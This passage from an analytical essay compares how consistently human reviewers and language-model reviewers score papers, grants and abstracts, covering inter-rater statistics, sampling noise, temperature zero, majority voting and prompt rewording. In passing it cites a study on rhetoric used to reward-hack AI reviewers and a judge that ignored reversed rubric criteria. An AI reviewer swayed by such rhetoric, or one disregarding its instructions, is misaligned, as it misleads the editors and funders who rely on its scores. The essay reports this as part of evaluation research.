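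Huang had only final scores, recorded after discussion. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a similar model to the first-round ratings and found a clear decline in the correlation between two independent readings of the same paper, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. The number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458 over the same period. Like Huang, they found no trend in the final scores.

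The decline reflects scores bunching together across the conference, which lowers the intraclass correlation, and does not mean that reviewers became careless. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among ratings of the same paper fell only slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05. Reviewers gave fewer clearly high ratings, and more papers ended up close to the cutoff.

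Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated running each conference twice, with an acceptance rate of 32%. A second set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the first set's choices in 2023 but only 47% in 2027. These rates correspond to kappas of about 0.36 and 0.22. Most of the drop in the last year came from the conference's decisions to cut the rating scale from six levels to four and the number of reviews per paper from nearly four to about three. These changes left so few possible average scores that 21% of the simulated papers tied exactly at the cutoff. The simulation selects papers on first-round scores alone, so it leaves out any corrections from rebuttals and discussion.

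Discussion made scores more alike. In 2025, among papers that authors did not withdraw, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.33, mostly because reviewers raised low ratings. Independent runs of a model involve no discussion, so the fair comparison is with first-round human scores.

People are about as inconsistent when they rate reviews as when they rate papers, according to *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, for which Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues collected ratings of 9,870 reviews at NeurIPS 2022. Padding a review with copied instructions and abstracts raised its average score from 3.73 to 4.29 on a seven-point scale. A study that asks people to compare human and AI reviews is subject to the same inconsistency and the same bias toward padded reviews.

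### Journal articles

Journals rarely review a submission twice, but most ask at least two referees. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how well such referees agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, and the average kappa was 0.17 in the studies that used it.

Even the average of 0.34 may be too high. It comes from a model that lets the true reliability vary from study to study. When Bornmann and colleagues assumed a single true value, which gives large studies more weight, the average was 0.23. Larger studies reported lower agreement. On the fitted trend, reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in one of 500. They attribute this to publication bias, because a small study is more likely to be published if it finds high agreement. Studies that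 did not describe their rating scale also reported higher agreement, which suggests that weaker studies overstate it.

Neither the academic discipline nor hiding the authors' names made a detectable difference in reviewer agreement, though only three of the coefficients came from journals known to hide names. The studies date from 1966 to 2008. About a third of the coefficients in the main analysis are for short abstracts, so the averages mix abstracts with full-length articles.

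### Grant proposals

The largest recent study of grant review, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers four Norwegian funders. It started with 134,991 reviews, all scored from 1 to 7, and kept 89,284 after exclusions. In calculating intraclass correlations, the researchers treated differences in how harshly reviewers score as error.

| Funder | One review | Average of the usual number | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
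|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

These funders average three to five reviews per application, well short of the number needed for the average score to have a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good".

Other funders' results look similar when single reviews and averages are compared separately. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017) cite single-review reliabilities of 0.19 to 0.23 in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Hesselberg and colleagues quote that study's reliability as 0.26 for a single rating, while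 *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes 0.38 to 0.55 for average ratings in different fields. These figures are compatible because, with nearly three ratings per proposal, a single-rating reliability of 0.26 implies about 0.50 for the average.

Foundation Dam's reviewers, whose scores were the most tightly bunched, had the lowest reliability of the four but also the smallest disagreements, on average 0.54 points from the mean score for the application. A small deviation from the mean therefore does not show that reviewers can tell proposals apart. One study that seems to be an exception to the general pattern used this measure, as Hesselberg and colleagues did for their main analysis. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among reviewers of proposals to a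 European Union fellowship programme, even before the reviewers met, but they measured agreement by the average deviation from the mean score.

Reviewers' general leniency or harshness explains little of their disagreement. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted every score for it, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. In-depth reviews showed 6% less disagreement than ordinary panel reviews. Reviews by specialists in the application's field showed 15% more disagreement, contrary to the prediction, although funders may send specialists the most difficult applications.

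Panels discuss applications partly to resolve such differences. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, tested this by recreating review panels of the US National Institutes of Health and giving several panels the same applications. Before discussion, Krippendorff's alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them. Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels agreed no more than chance would predict, which someone observing a single panel would have missed.

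*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) further analyzed these reviews, using the scores and written critiques that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. It found no agreement on quality and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the proposal. According to the University of Wisconsin's account of the study, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one reason was that reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. These findings call for caution because the set of applications was small. If nearly all of them were strong, as the title of Hamilton's article suggests, reliability would be low even with careful reviewers.

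Agreement also depends on whether an application is strong or weak. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. If fundable scores are rare, chance explains part of this gap, because two reviewers are less likely to both give a fundable score by chance. Even so, a funder with money for one proposal in ten has to choose among the top-scoring applications.

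Reviewers can agree considerably more under different arrangements. Bornmann and colleagues describe an Australian trial in which a few highly qualified, paid readers each rated every proposal in their subfield. With an average of 4.3 readers per proposal, ratings of the applicants reached a reliability of 0.88, which implies about 0.63 for a single reader. Applicants' track records may be easier to judge than their plans, but the result still suggests that some of the usual disagreement arises because each reviewer sees only a few proposals, and different reviewers see different ones.

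Low human agreement also limits how closely a model can match human scores, but a model can still agree with a reviewer more closely than a second reviewer would. If two reviews correlate at 0.25 only because both partly reflect the same underlying quality, a judge that measured that quality perfectly would correlate at 0.5, the square root of 0.25, with each of them. The limit is therefore higher than the one given in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), which treats the typical correlations between grant reviewers, 0.2 to 0.4, as an upper bound for any other method.

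### Screening for medical reviews

Systematic reviewers commonly screen studies in pairs. In *A Mixed-Methods Review of the Systematic Reviewer's Inter-Reviewer Reliability*, Hanegraaf, Mosselman and colleagues searched published reviews for kappas, which measure agreement between reviewers, to use as a baseline for AI. Most of the reviews reported none, and those that reported one were inconsistent about which step it described. The values varied, probably with the researchers' experience, and Hanegraaf and colleagues found no accepted standard.

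A kappa is of little use unless the reader knows which screening step it comes from. Eligible studies are usually much rarer among titles and abstracts than among the studies that remain for full-text reading, and rarity alone lowers kappa. Someone who compared a model's kappa for abstracts with the human kappa for full texts might conclude that the model was worse, even if it was just as accurate.

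A human baseline needs to come from the same documents, and the same step of the review, as the model's result. For risk-of-bias ratings, the weights for near misses also have to match. In legal review, the share of responsive documents can differ greatly between lawsuits, so a kappa from one case is a poor baseline for another.

### One person, two readings

None of these designs shows whether a reviewer would give the same verdict twice. Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that divides noise into three kinds. *Level noise* is a lasting difference in severity between reviewers. *Pattern noise* is a reviewer's lasting reaction to a particular kind of document, such as a dislike of qualitative studies. *Occasion noise*, which these designs do not measure, is whatever would change if the same person reviewed the same document on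 another day.

When two people disagree, all three kinds of noise may contribute. When one person reads the documents twice, severity and lasting preferences stay the same, and only occasion noise separates the two sets of scores. The test-retest correlation is therefore

$$r_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_p^2}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance between documents, $\sigma_p^2$ the variance from pattern noise and $\sigma_o^2$ the variance from occasion noise. Agreement between people has the same denominator but only $\sigma_d^2$ on top, before severity lowers it further. People should thus agree with themselves at least as well as they agree with each other.

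Scores from different reviewers are not enough to work out how much more closely a reviewer would agree with their own earlier scores than with another reviewer's. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, the variance that reviewers shared was 1.28 and the variance particular to one reviewer was 1.27. If the variance particular to one reviewer came entirely from lasting preferences, a reviewer who read the same papers again would repeat every score, apart from a possible constant shift. If it came entirely from passing moods and lapses of attention, the two sets of scores would correlate at only 0.50. An even mixture would give 0.75. A model whose reruns correlate at 0.8 could therefore be more or less consistent than one of these reviewers.

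Hamilton quotes an investigator who called the grant reviewers "internally consistent". This refers to how they turned weaknesses into scores across different applications, and does not mean that anyone scored the same application twice.

Studies that do ask for a second reading have to deal with memory. Suppose a reviewer remembers the first score for a share $m$ of the documents and simply repeats it, and judges the rest afresh with a true self-agreement of $r$. If the remembered documents are typical of the whole set, the observed correlation is

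$$r_{\text{observed}} = m + (1-m)\,r$$

If a reviewer's true consistency is 0.60 and they remember 30% of the documents, the study will measure 0.72. If they remember half, it will measure 0.80. Kappa rises in the same way.

A longer interval weakens the reviewer's memory of the first reading, but it also gives the reviewer time to learn or change standards, which also lowers the correlation. Researchers can instead mix the repeated items into a normal workload without announcing them, and ask at the end whether the reviewer recognised any. This is practical for abstracts, which a screener reads by the thousand, but much harder for conference papers, for which Arbuzov and colleagues allot three hours per review, and harder still for long grant proposals on distinctive topics. A test-retest figure for people therefore means little without the interval between readings and the number of items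 in between. Reruns of a model have no memory of earlier runs, so a comparison that doesn't correct for reviewers' memory favours the people.

### Information or noise?

Some researchers think that reviewers ought to disagree. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who regarded too much agreement as a sign that an editor had chosen redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that low agreement may reflect a wide range of competent views on the panel. An editor who picks a statistician and a clinician wants them to notice different things. On this view, a high intraclass correlation could mean that the second review added little.

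Cortes and Lawrence argue that reviewers can be consistent and still wrong. Two committees that chose papers by the number of references, for example, would agree perfectly but choose badly. Since any process makes errors, they prefer errors that vary between committees, so that a type of paper undervalued by one has a chance with the next. They also followed up the papers accepted in 2014 and found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations (0.05). Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, but this result is a reason not to treat consistency as the only goal, because a process that reproduced the scores exactly would have predicted citations no better.

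The objection to reviewer disagreement is that an author's result should not depend on who happened to receive the paper. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is legitimate, but argue that the reason for it stops mattering once a different set of reviewers would probably reverse the decision. They compare reviewers to a thermometer, where a difference of 0.3 °C between readings is tolerable but a difference of 3 °C is not, however good the explanation.

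Much of this dispute disappears once we distinguish disagreement between reviewers from disagreement between decisions. Bailar's and Langfeldt's case is about reviewers within a panel. Two panels that each had a statistician and a clinician might reach the same decision even if the members of each panel disagreed sharply. The NeurIPS experiments tested whether committees reached the same decisions after pooling and discussing their reviews, and kappa was still only about a third. Diversity within a committee cannot justify that result, but it may help explain it, because three or four people are too few to represent every competent view. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, averaging nine reviews raises reliability to 0.75, and averaging 27 raises it to 0.90.

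Adding reviewers would not remove all disagreement, because some of it reflects a lack of consensus about what makes research good. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. The co-authors knew these papers as well as anyone, but they disagreed on which of two was better roughly a third of the time.

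Whether disagreement between reviewers is useful depends on what the reader does with the reviews. An author revising a paper benefits when two reviewers find different faults, and an editor benefits from learning that one reviewer found an error in a proof. When a committee just averages the scores and applies a cutoff, it loses that information, and the disagreement makes the paper's acceptance partly a matter of chance.

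## Running the same review again

A language model that reviews the same document twice often gives two different verdicts, even though the instructions and settings are the same.

### Why identical input gives different verdicts

The most familiar cause of differences between runs is the random sampling of tokens, which makes the texts diverge quickly. If two runs have a 99% chance of matching at each token, the chance that their texts are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500.

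Differences between runs are often harmless, because two runs can describe the same flaw in different words and give the same score. But when a model reasons before giving its verdict, a token sampled early in that reasoning can also determine what the model examines. A run that starts by checking a proof may find an error that a run starting with the choice of datasets never looks for.

The variance of a score $S$ therefore has two parts. If $C$ is the critique that the model writes before scoring, then

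$$\text{Var}(S) = E[\text{Var}(S \mid C)] + \text{Var}(E[S \mid C])$$

The first part is how much the score would vary if the model scored the same critique repeatedly. The second is how much the expected score differs between critiques.

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had models review 24 submissions to the ICLR conference on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 count as accepting. When two Gemini models reviewed the papers a second time, 8 of about 48 verdicts switched between accept and reject. When the same models rated existing critiques twice, only 5 of 96 pairs of ratings differed. Most of the noise in these models therefore seems to arise while they write the critique, though the comparison is rough because they rated the existing critiques without seeing the papers. Two Claude Opus models changed too few verdicts in either test to show where their noise arises.

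### What temperature zero fixes and what it leaves

Temperature zero stops the random draws, but the output can still change, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly between runs.

Each probability comes from sums of thousands of numbers, which computers store with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 because rounding removes the 1, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding the 1 gives 1.

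Commercial services process many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the software adds the numbers in a long sum, so the same request may get slightly different probabilities at a busy hour and a quiet one. This usually doesn't change the output. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, their order can flip, and the two runs then diverge just as they would after a random draw. Customers of a shared service cannot see or control what else is in the batch. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can avoid the problem by processing one document at a time with fixed software.

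*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small, now old models, choose the better of two short answers. Setting the temperature to zero made their choices more consistent, but some still changed. The paper names batching and floating-point arithmetic as possible reasons. Answer order may also explain some of these changes, since it varied in the main experiment and may have varied in the trials at temperature zero.

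A perfectly repeatable verdict can be one that only a minority of sampled runs would give. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of opening its review by noting a missing comparison, which leads it to reject the paper. It has a 30% chance of opening by praising the theory and a 30% chance of opening by praising the data, and both lead it to accept. With ordinary sampling, 60% of runs accept the paper. At temperature zero, every run opens with the missing comparison and rejects the paper.

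Haldar and Hockenmaier tested how turning off sampling affects accuracy. Three open-weight models judged whether short summaries were factually consistent with news articles. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Single run, average | No sampling | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
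| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling, by setting the temperature to zero, hurts performance. The evidence that it does worse than a single ordinary run is thin, because the losses are 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the typical spread between runs of the same model. The evidence is clearer for majority voting, which beat both a single ordinary run and temperature zero for all three judges. Temperature zero suits a user who needs to reproduce a result, but it doesn't show how close the verdict was.

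### How often models repeat a score

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested how often models give a research paper the same score on a rerun. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the team had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions. This produced nearly 14,000 reviews, which implies about seven models. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a little over 30%. All ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

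Voss treats even a one-point change between two readings as a basic failure for a reviewer. That is a severe standard, and the conference experiments on human reviewers did not measure whether people would meet it. The figure of 56.5% also sounds worse than it is, because ten matching scores are a strict test. Suppose that every run has the same chance $p$ of giving the paper's usual score. Apart from the tiny chance that every run gives the same unusual score, the probability that $n$ runs all agree is

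$$a_n = p^n$$

All ten runs agree about 57% of the time when $p$ is 94.5%, but only about 31% of the time when $p$ is 89%. GPT-6-Sol and the two less steady models therefore differ by only five or six points on a single run, but by much more in how often all ten runs agree.

Rates from studies with different numbers of runs cannot be compared directly. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote follow-ups to published research, and automated judges checked the resulting papers, code and logs against conditions that scientists had set. Over four runs on 52 submissions, GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade each time for 86.5% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%. Opus 5.5's rate is close to the 56.5% for GPT-6-Sol, which had to repeat its verdict across ten runs rather than four.

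*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) collected two independent reviews of each version of 150 ICLR submissions. Its most consistent reviewers changed the rating in 5 to 6% of cases. By contrast, Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations that Haldar and Hockenmaier asked it to compare. The formula puts these results on one scale.

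| Source | Judge | Runs | All runs agree | Implied $p$ | Implied agreement over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leysen and colleagues | Steadiest reviewers, whole papers | 2 | about 94.5% | 97% | 75% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, papers with code and logs | 4 | 86.5% | 96% | 70% |
| Voss | GPT-6-Sol, research papers | 10 | 56.5% | 94.5% | 56.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, papers with code and logs | 4 | 57.7% | 87% | 25% |
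| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Qwen 3, short conversations | 3 | 61.3% | 85% | 20% |

The last two columns are only a rough guide. The judges used different scales, and a judge with few options is more likely to repeat a verdict. The conversion also wrongly assumes that every document is equally hard to judge consistently. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and defined the *flip rate* as the share of trials that did not give the most common verdict. The average was 13.6%. If every question had that flip rate, the chance of 50 matching verdicts on any one question would be less than one in a thousand. But GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. Each model also had a flip rate above 20% on eight other questions. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one question, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

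Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, so these figures describe hard cases. Varying the order of the answers may also have inflated them. A flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. With two possible verdicts and a flip rate of $f$, two runs disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$, so a question with a flip rate of 14% gets conflicting verdicts in about 24% of pairs of runs.

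Because some papers' scores are noisier than others', the share of papers that got the same score in all ten runs is hard to interpret. GPT-6-Sol's 56.5% could mean that every paper had a 5.5% chance of an unusual score on each run, in which case two runs would match about 90% of the time. It could also mean that 56.5% of the papers always got the same score, while each of the rest got one score 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Two runs would then match only 79% of the time. The share of matching pairs of runs, from which Fleiss' kappa is calculated, is a better statistic, and its expected value is the same for three runs as for ten.

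Krippendorff's alpha shares this advantage because it also works with pairs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on alpha, so they used three. On factual consistency, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for the DeepSeek model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the same models chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the texts were short, so the values are weak evidence of how consistently a current model would review a whole paper.

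Reliability also depended on the criterion. DeepSeek and Qwen 3 scored the coherence and factual consistency of summaries quite reliably, but all three models had low alphas for fluency. One possible reason is that most machine-written summaries are fluent, so their true scores hardly vary.

### The size of the changes

The standard deviation of a paper's scores across runs shows how far apart two runs are likely to be. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review ten ICLR papers ten times each. The standard deviation was about 0.5 rating points for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open-weight models, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two runs differ by an average of 0.6 points for the four steadiest models and 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten papers are too few to show how much the variation depends on the type of paper.

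Scores also tend to vary little between runs when a model uses only a small part of its scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of Guo's 24 papers a 2.

### Why steady scores can give unsteady decisions

A decision changes only when a score crosses a threshold, so the effect of noise depends on how close the document is to it. Suppose a paper's average score over many runs is $m$, the cutoff is $c$ and the standard deviation between runs is $s$. With normally distributed scores, the chance that one run accepts the paper is

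$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-c}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs reach opposite decisions with probability $2q(1-q)$. The table shows this probability for the smallest and largest standard deviations in *Style over Substance?*.

| Distance from the cutoff | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 27% | 45% |
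| 1 point | 4% | 33% |
| 2 points | under 0.1% | 10% |

A paper right at the cutoff is equally likely to be accepted or rejected on each run, whether the model is steady or noisy. With the steady model, however, far fewer papers are close enough to the cutoff to be at risk of a reversal. The rate of reversals therefore depends on the documents as well as the model. A conference that receives many borderline papers will see more reversals than one with a clear divide between good and bad papers.

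Coarse scales make the problem worse. The twenty models in Guo's study gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and the acceptance threshold lies between those two ratings, so almost any change of rating also changed the verdict. When Guo reran four models on the 24 papers, the verdict changed on one paper for Claude Opus 4.6, one for Opus 5.5, three for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and five for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of those five papers, two moved up and three moved down, so the number accepted fell by only one. Comparing only the acceptance rates would have missed most of these reversals.

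When a venue accepts a fixed share of papers, a decision can change even if the rating does not. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer rates every submission and the top 27.4% are accepted. On a form with six levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 99% of the papers "weak accept" or higher, so nearly all of them shared three levels. The cutoff therefore tends to fall among papers with the same rating, and the simulation breaks these ties at random. To separate their experiment's effect from this random variation, they replaced an accepted paper's review with a second review of the same version and counted how often the paper lost its place.

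Lee and colleagues found that when judges graded by checklist, their answers to the narrow individual questions were steady, but their overall decisions were less so. The strict grading rule helps explain the difference. A submission meets a condition only if it passes every question under it, so one changed answer can reverse the result.

If a checklist has 20 questions and each answer has a 98% chance of staying the same on a rerun, there is a 67% chance that all 20 stay the same. Not every change affects the grade. If a submission must pass every question, one that clearly fails two will fail again whatever happens to the other 18, but the grade of one that clearly passes 19 depends on the last answer. Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient rule, which requires 90% of the answers to be passes. This makes grades more stable for submissions with a single doubtful answer, but less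 stable for those with about 90% passes. None of the 135 submissions in the full benchmark met all the conditions, so some of the agreement between runs may come from clear failures that any judge would recognise.

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated laboratories, shows how one item can decide a whole score. The judge graded the agents' work rather than documents, but the arithmetic is the same. It graded 36 pieces of work three times each, and the scores usually varied by only 2 or 3 points out of 100. The average variation does not reveal that two pieces of work scored zero in some gradings and above zero in others. Both times, the cause was an essential item with a sharp boundary for full credit.

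### Voting and averaging over several runs

The usual remedy is to run the review several times and take the most common verdict. If each run gives that verdict with probability $p$, and there are only two options, an odd number of runs $k$ produces it with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

| Chance of the usual verdict in one run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs |
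|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Majority voting over repeated runs is least efficient for the papers that need it most, those whose verdicts vary from run to run. If a paper has a 90% chance of getting its usual verdict on each run, three runs are enough for the majority to match that verdict at least 95% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it would take about 65 runs.

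This explains why majority votes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* needed so many trials to become reliable. Yagubyan repeatedly sampled from the 50 trials for each question and checked whether the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched it 86% of the time on average. Reaching 95% took 11 trials, or 15 on the noisiest questions, and going beyond about 20 added little. Three trials would be enough to reach 95% if every question had the average flip rate. The other eight are needed because verdicts split almost evenly on a minority of questions, which lowers the average match rate.

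The figure of 11 runs is therefore specific to those 29 pairs of short answers, and a set with fewer close calls would need fewer runs. The 50-trial verdict is also only the models' most common answer, so the curve shows how fast a vote settles, not how often it is right.

Averaging does the same for numerical scores, and it keeps information that a vote discards. If a single run has standard deviation $s$, the average of $k$ runs has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging six runs of Gemini 3.5 Flash would reduce its standard deviation from 1.24 to about 0.5, the level of a single run of the steadier models. Voting and averaging can lead to different decisions. If three runs score a paper 5, 5 and 8 and the pass mark is 6, the paper fails by majority vote but passes on its average of 6. Whoever uses the scores should choose the method before seeing them.

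Less noise should also make scores agree better with human judgements. If $R_1$ is the reliability of a single run and $R_k$ that of an average of $k$, classical test theory predicts that the correlation with any outside measure will grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{R_k / R_1}$$

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* measured the rank correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of abstracts and the papers' results in human review. Across 230 papers, it was 0.396 for one run and 0.482 for the average of five. In theory, the average should have reached about 0.54, because averaging five runs should raise reliability from 0.417 to about 0.78, and the correlation by 37%. The shortfall may be chance, since the sample is small and the correlation did not always rise as more runs were averaged.

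Accept-or-reject decisions in the same experiment barely improved with more runs. With a pass mark of 6, kappa was 0.046 for both one run and five. When the researchers moved the pass mark so that the model rejected about the right share of papers, kappa rose to 0.288 for a single run, then fluctuated without a trend as they added runs. The original pass mark did not suit how the model used the scale, and rerunning the review could not correct that.

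Taking the majority answer to each checklist question before calculating the grade makes the grade more consistent. In the example with 20 questions, using three runs would cut the chance of an unusual answer on each question from 2% to about 0.1%, and raise the chance of getting the usual answer to all 20 from 67% to 98%. Real checklists will gain less, because their unusual answers tend to cluster on a few ambiguous questions. Lee and colleagues combine four runs of GPT-6 Astra question by question in this way, though an odd number would avoid ties.

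Cost rarely prevents repeated reviews. Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review at list prices, and about 29 cents with Claude Sonnet 5.5, so 11 reviews of one paper by that model would cost a little over three dollars. They also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each rating instead of writing text. Averaging the six ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives a finer score from a single call, so repeated sampling isn't needed to estimate those probabilities.

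Running a review again doesn't give the model any new information. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Mike Thelwall, who found that a model's scores for research quality had limited reliability unless he averaged several runs. In their own study, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models biomedical abstracts. The best model could tell articles that several experts had recommended from articles that none had, with an accuracy above 80%. When the task was to sort recommended articles into "good", "very good" and "exceptional", accuracy stayed below 50%. Averaging many runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's judgement of the abstract, but the details that separate a good study from an exceptional one may be in the full text. Extra runs also don't correct errors caused by the wording of the instructions or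 the choice of model.

The split between runs is worth keeping because it shows which papers need more attention. A majority vote accepts both a paper that all ten runs accept and one that six accept and four reject. An editor with time to read only some submissions would do well to start with the one with the split vote.

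## Rewording the instructions or the document

If the wording of a model's instructions doesn't matter, the model should give a document the same verdict under alternate forms of the instructions, apart from the usual variation between runs. The document's wording can change too, as when an author revises a paper's prose but not its results.

### Which rewordings are fair

A reworded instruction is a fair alternate form if it keeps the criteria, the scale and the standard for each score. The phrasing, the model's role and the layout of the answer may differ. For example, *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of short texts, includes the prompts "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both of which allow only yes or no as an answer.

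Small wording mistakes can make the test unfair. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, since withdrawn, one wording swapped the meaning of yes and no, so a judge that followed both wordings correctly seemed to contradict itself. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) treats asking whether a reply is "understandable" as equivalent to asking whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". But a reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so the longer wording arguably sets a stricter standard.

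Changing the role given to the model can also change the standard it applies. Calling it an expert reviewer is probably harmless, but calling it a strict one should lower its scores. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched five models from a standard to a strict review prompt, and the average score for full papers fell by 1.36 points. This drop doesn't measure the models' reliability, because they were following a different instruction.

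Rewording the descriptions of the score levels changes what the score measures. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) had a model rate how similar two documents were. A rubric that reserved the top score for equivalent documents produced consistently lower scores than one that rewarded a shared topic.

Changing the output format usually has little effect on a model's ratings, but changing the scores it can choose from can alter them. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 rated 2,780 journal articles from 1 to 4, based on their titles and abstracts. In one set of whole-number ratings, 2,643 articles got a 3. When the prompt allowed any value between the whole numbers, the model used at least 14 different scores.

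A model can also pass a rewording test by ignoring the instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria in rubrics for health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. A good test therefore includes a version of the instructions that should change the result.

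### How to run the test

The researcher first fixes the rubric, including what each score means, and then writes several versions of the instructions around it. Automatic checks can confirm that every version allows the same answers and that "yes" always means the same thing. Experts who did not write the versions should decide whether they all require the same judgement. Subasic and colleagues had three people rate each pair of wordings for equivalence, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran only structural checks and acknowledge that no independent judge confirmed that their pairs were equivalent.

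The model should review every document under every wording of the instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues used only two of their five wordings on each text. This is enough to measure the overall effect of rewording, but it cannot show which wording gives the most consistent reviews, because different texts were paired with different wordings.

Each version also needs at least two runs per document, or noise between runs will look like an effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues had each judge assess every text twice with one wording and twice with another, then subtracted the agreement between runs with the same wording from the agreement between runs with different wordings. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. On three tasks with two possible answers, it lowered agreement by 3 to 6 points.

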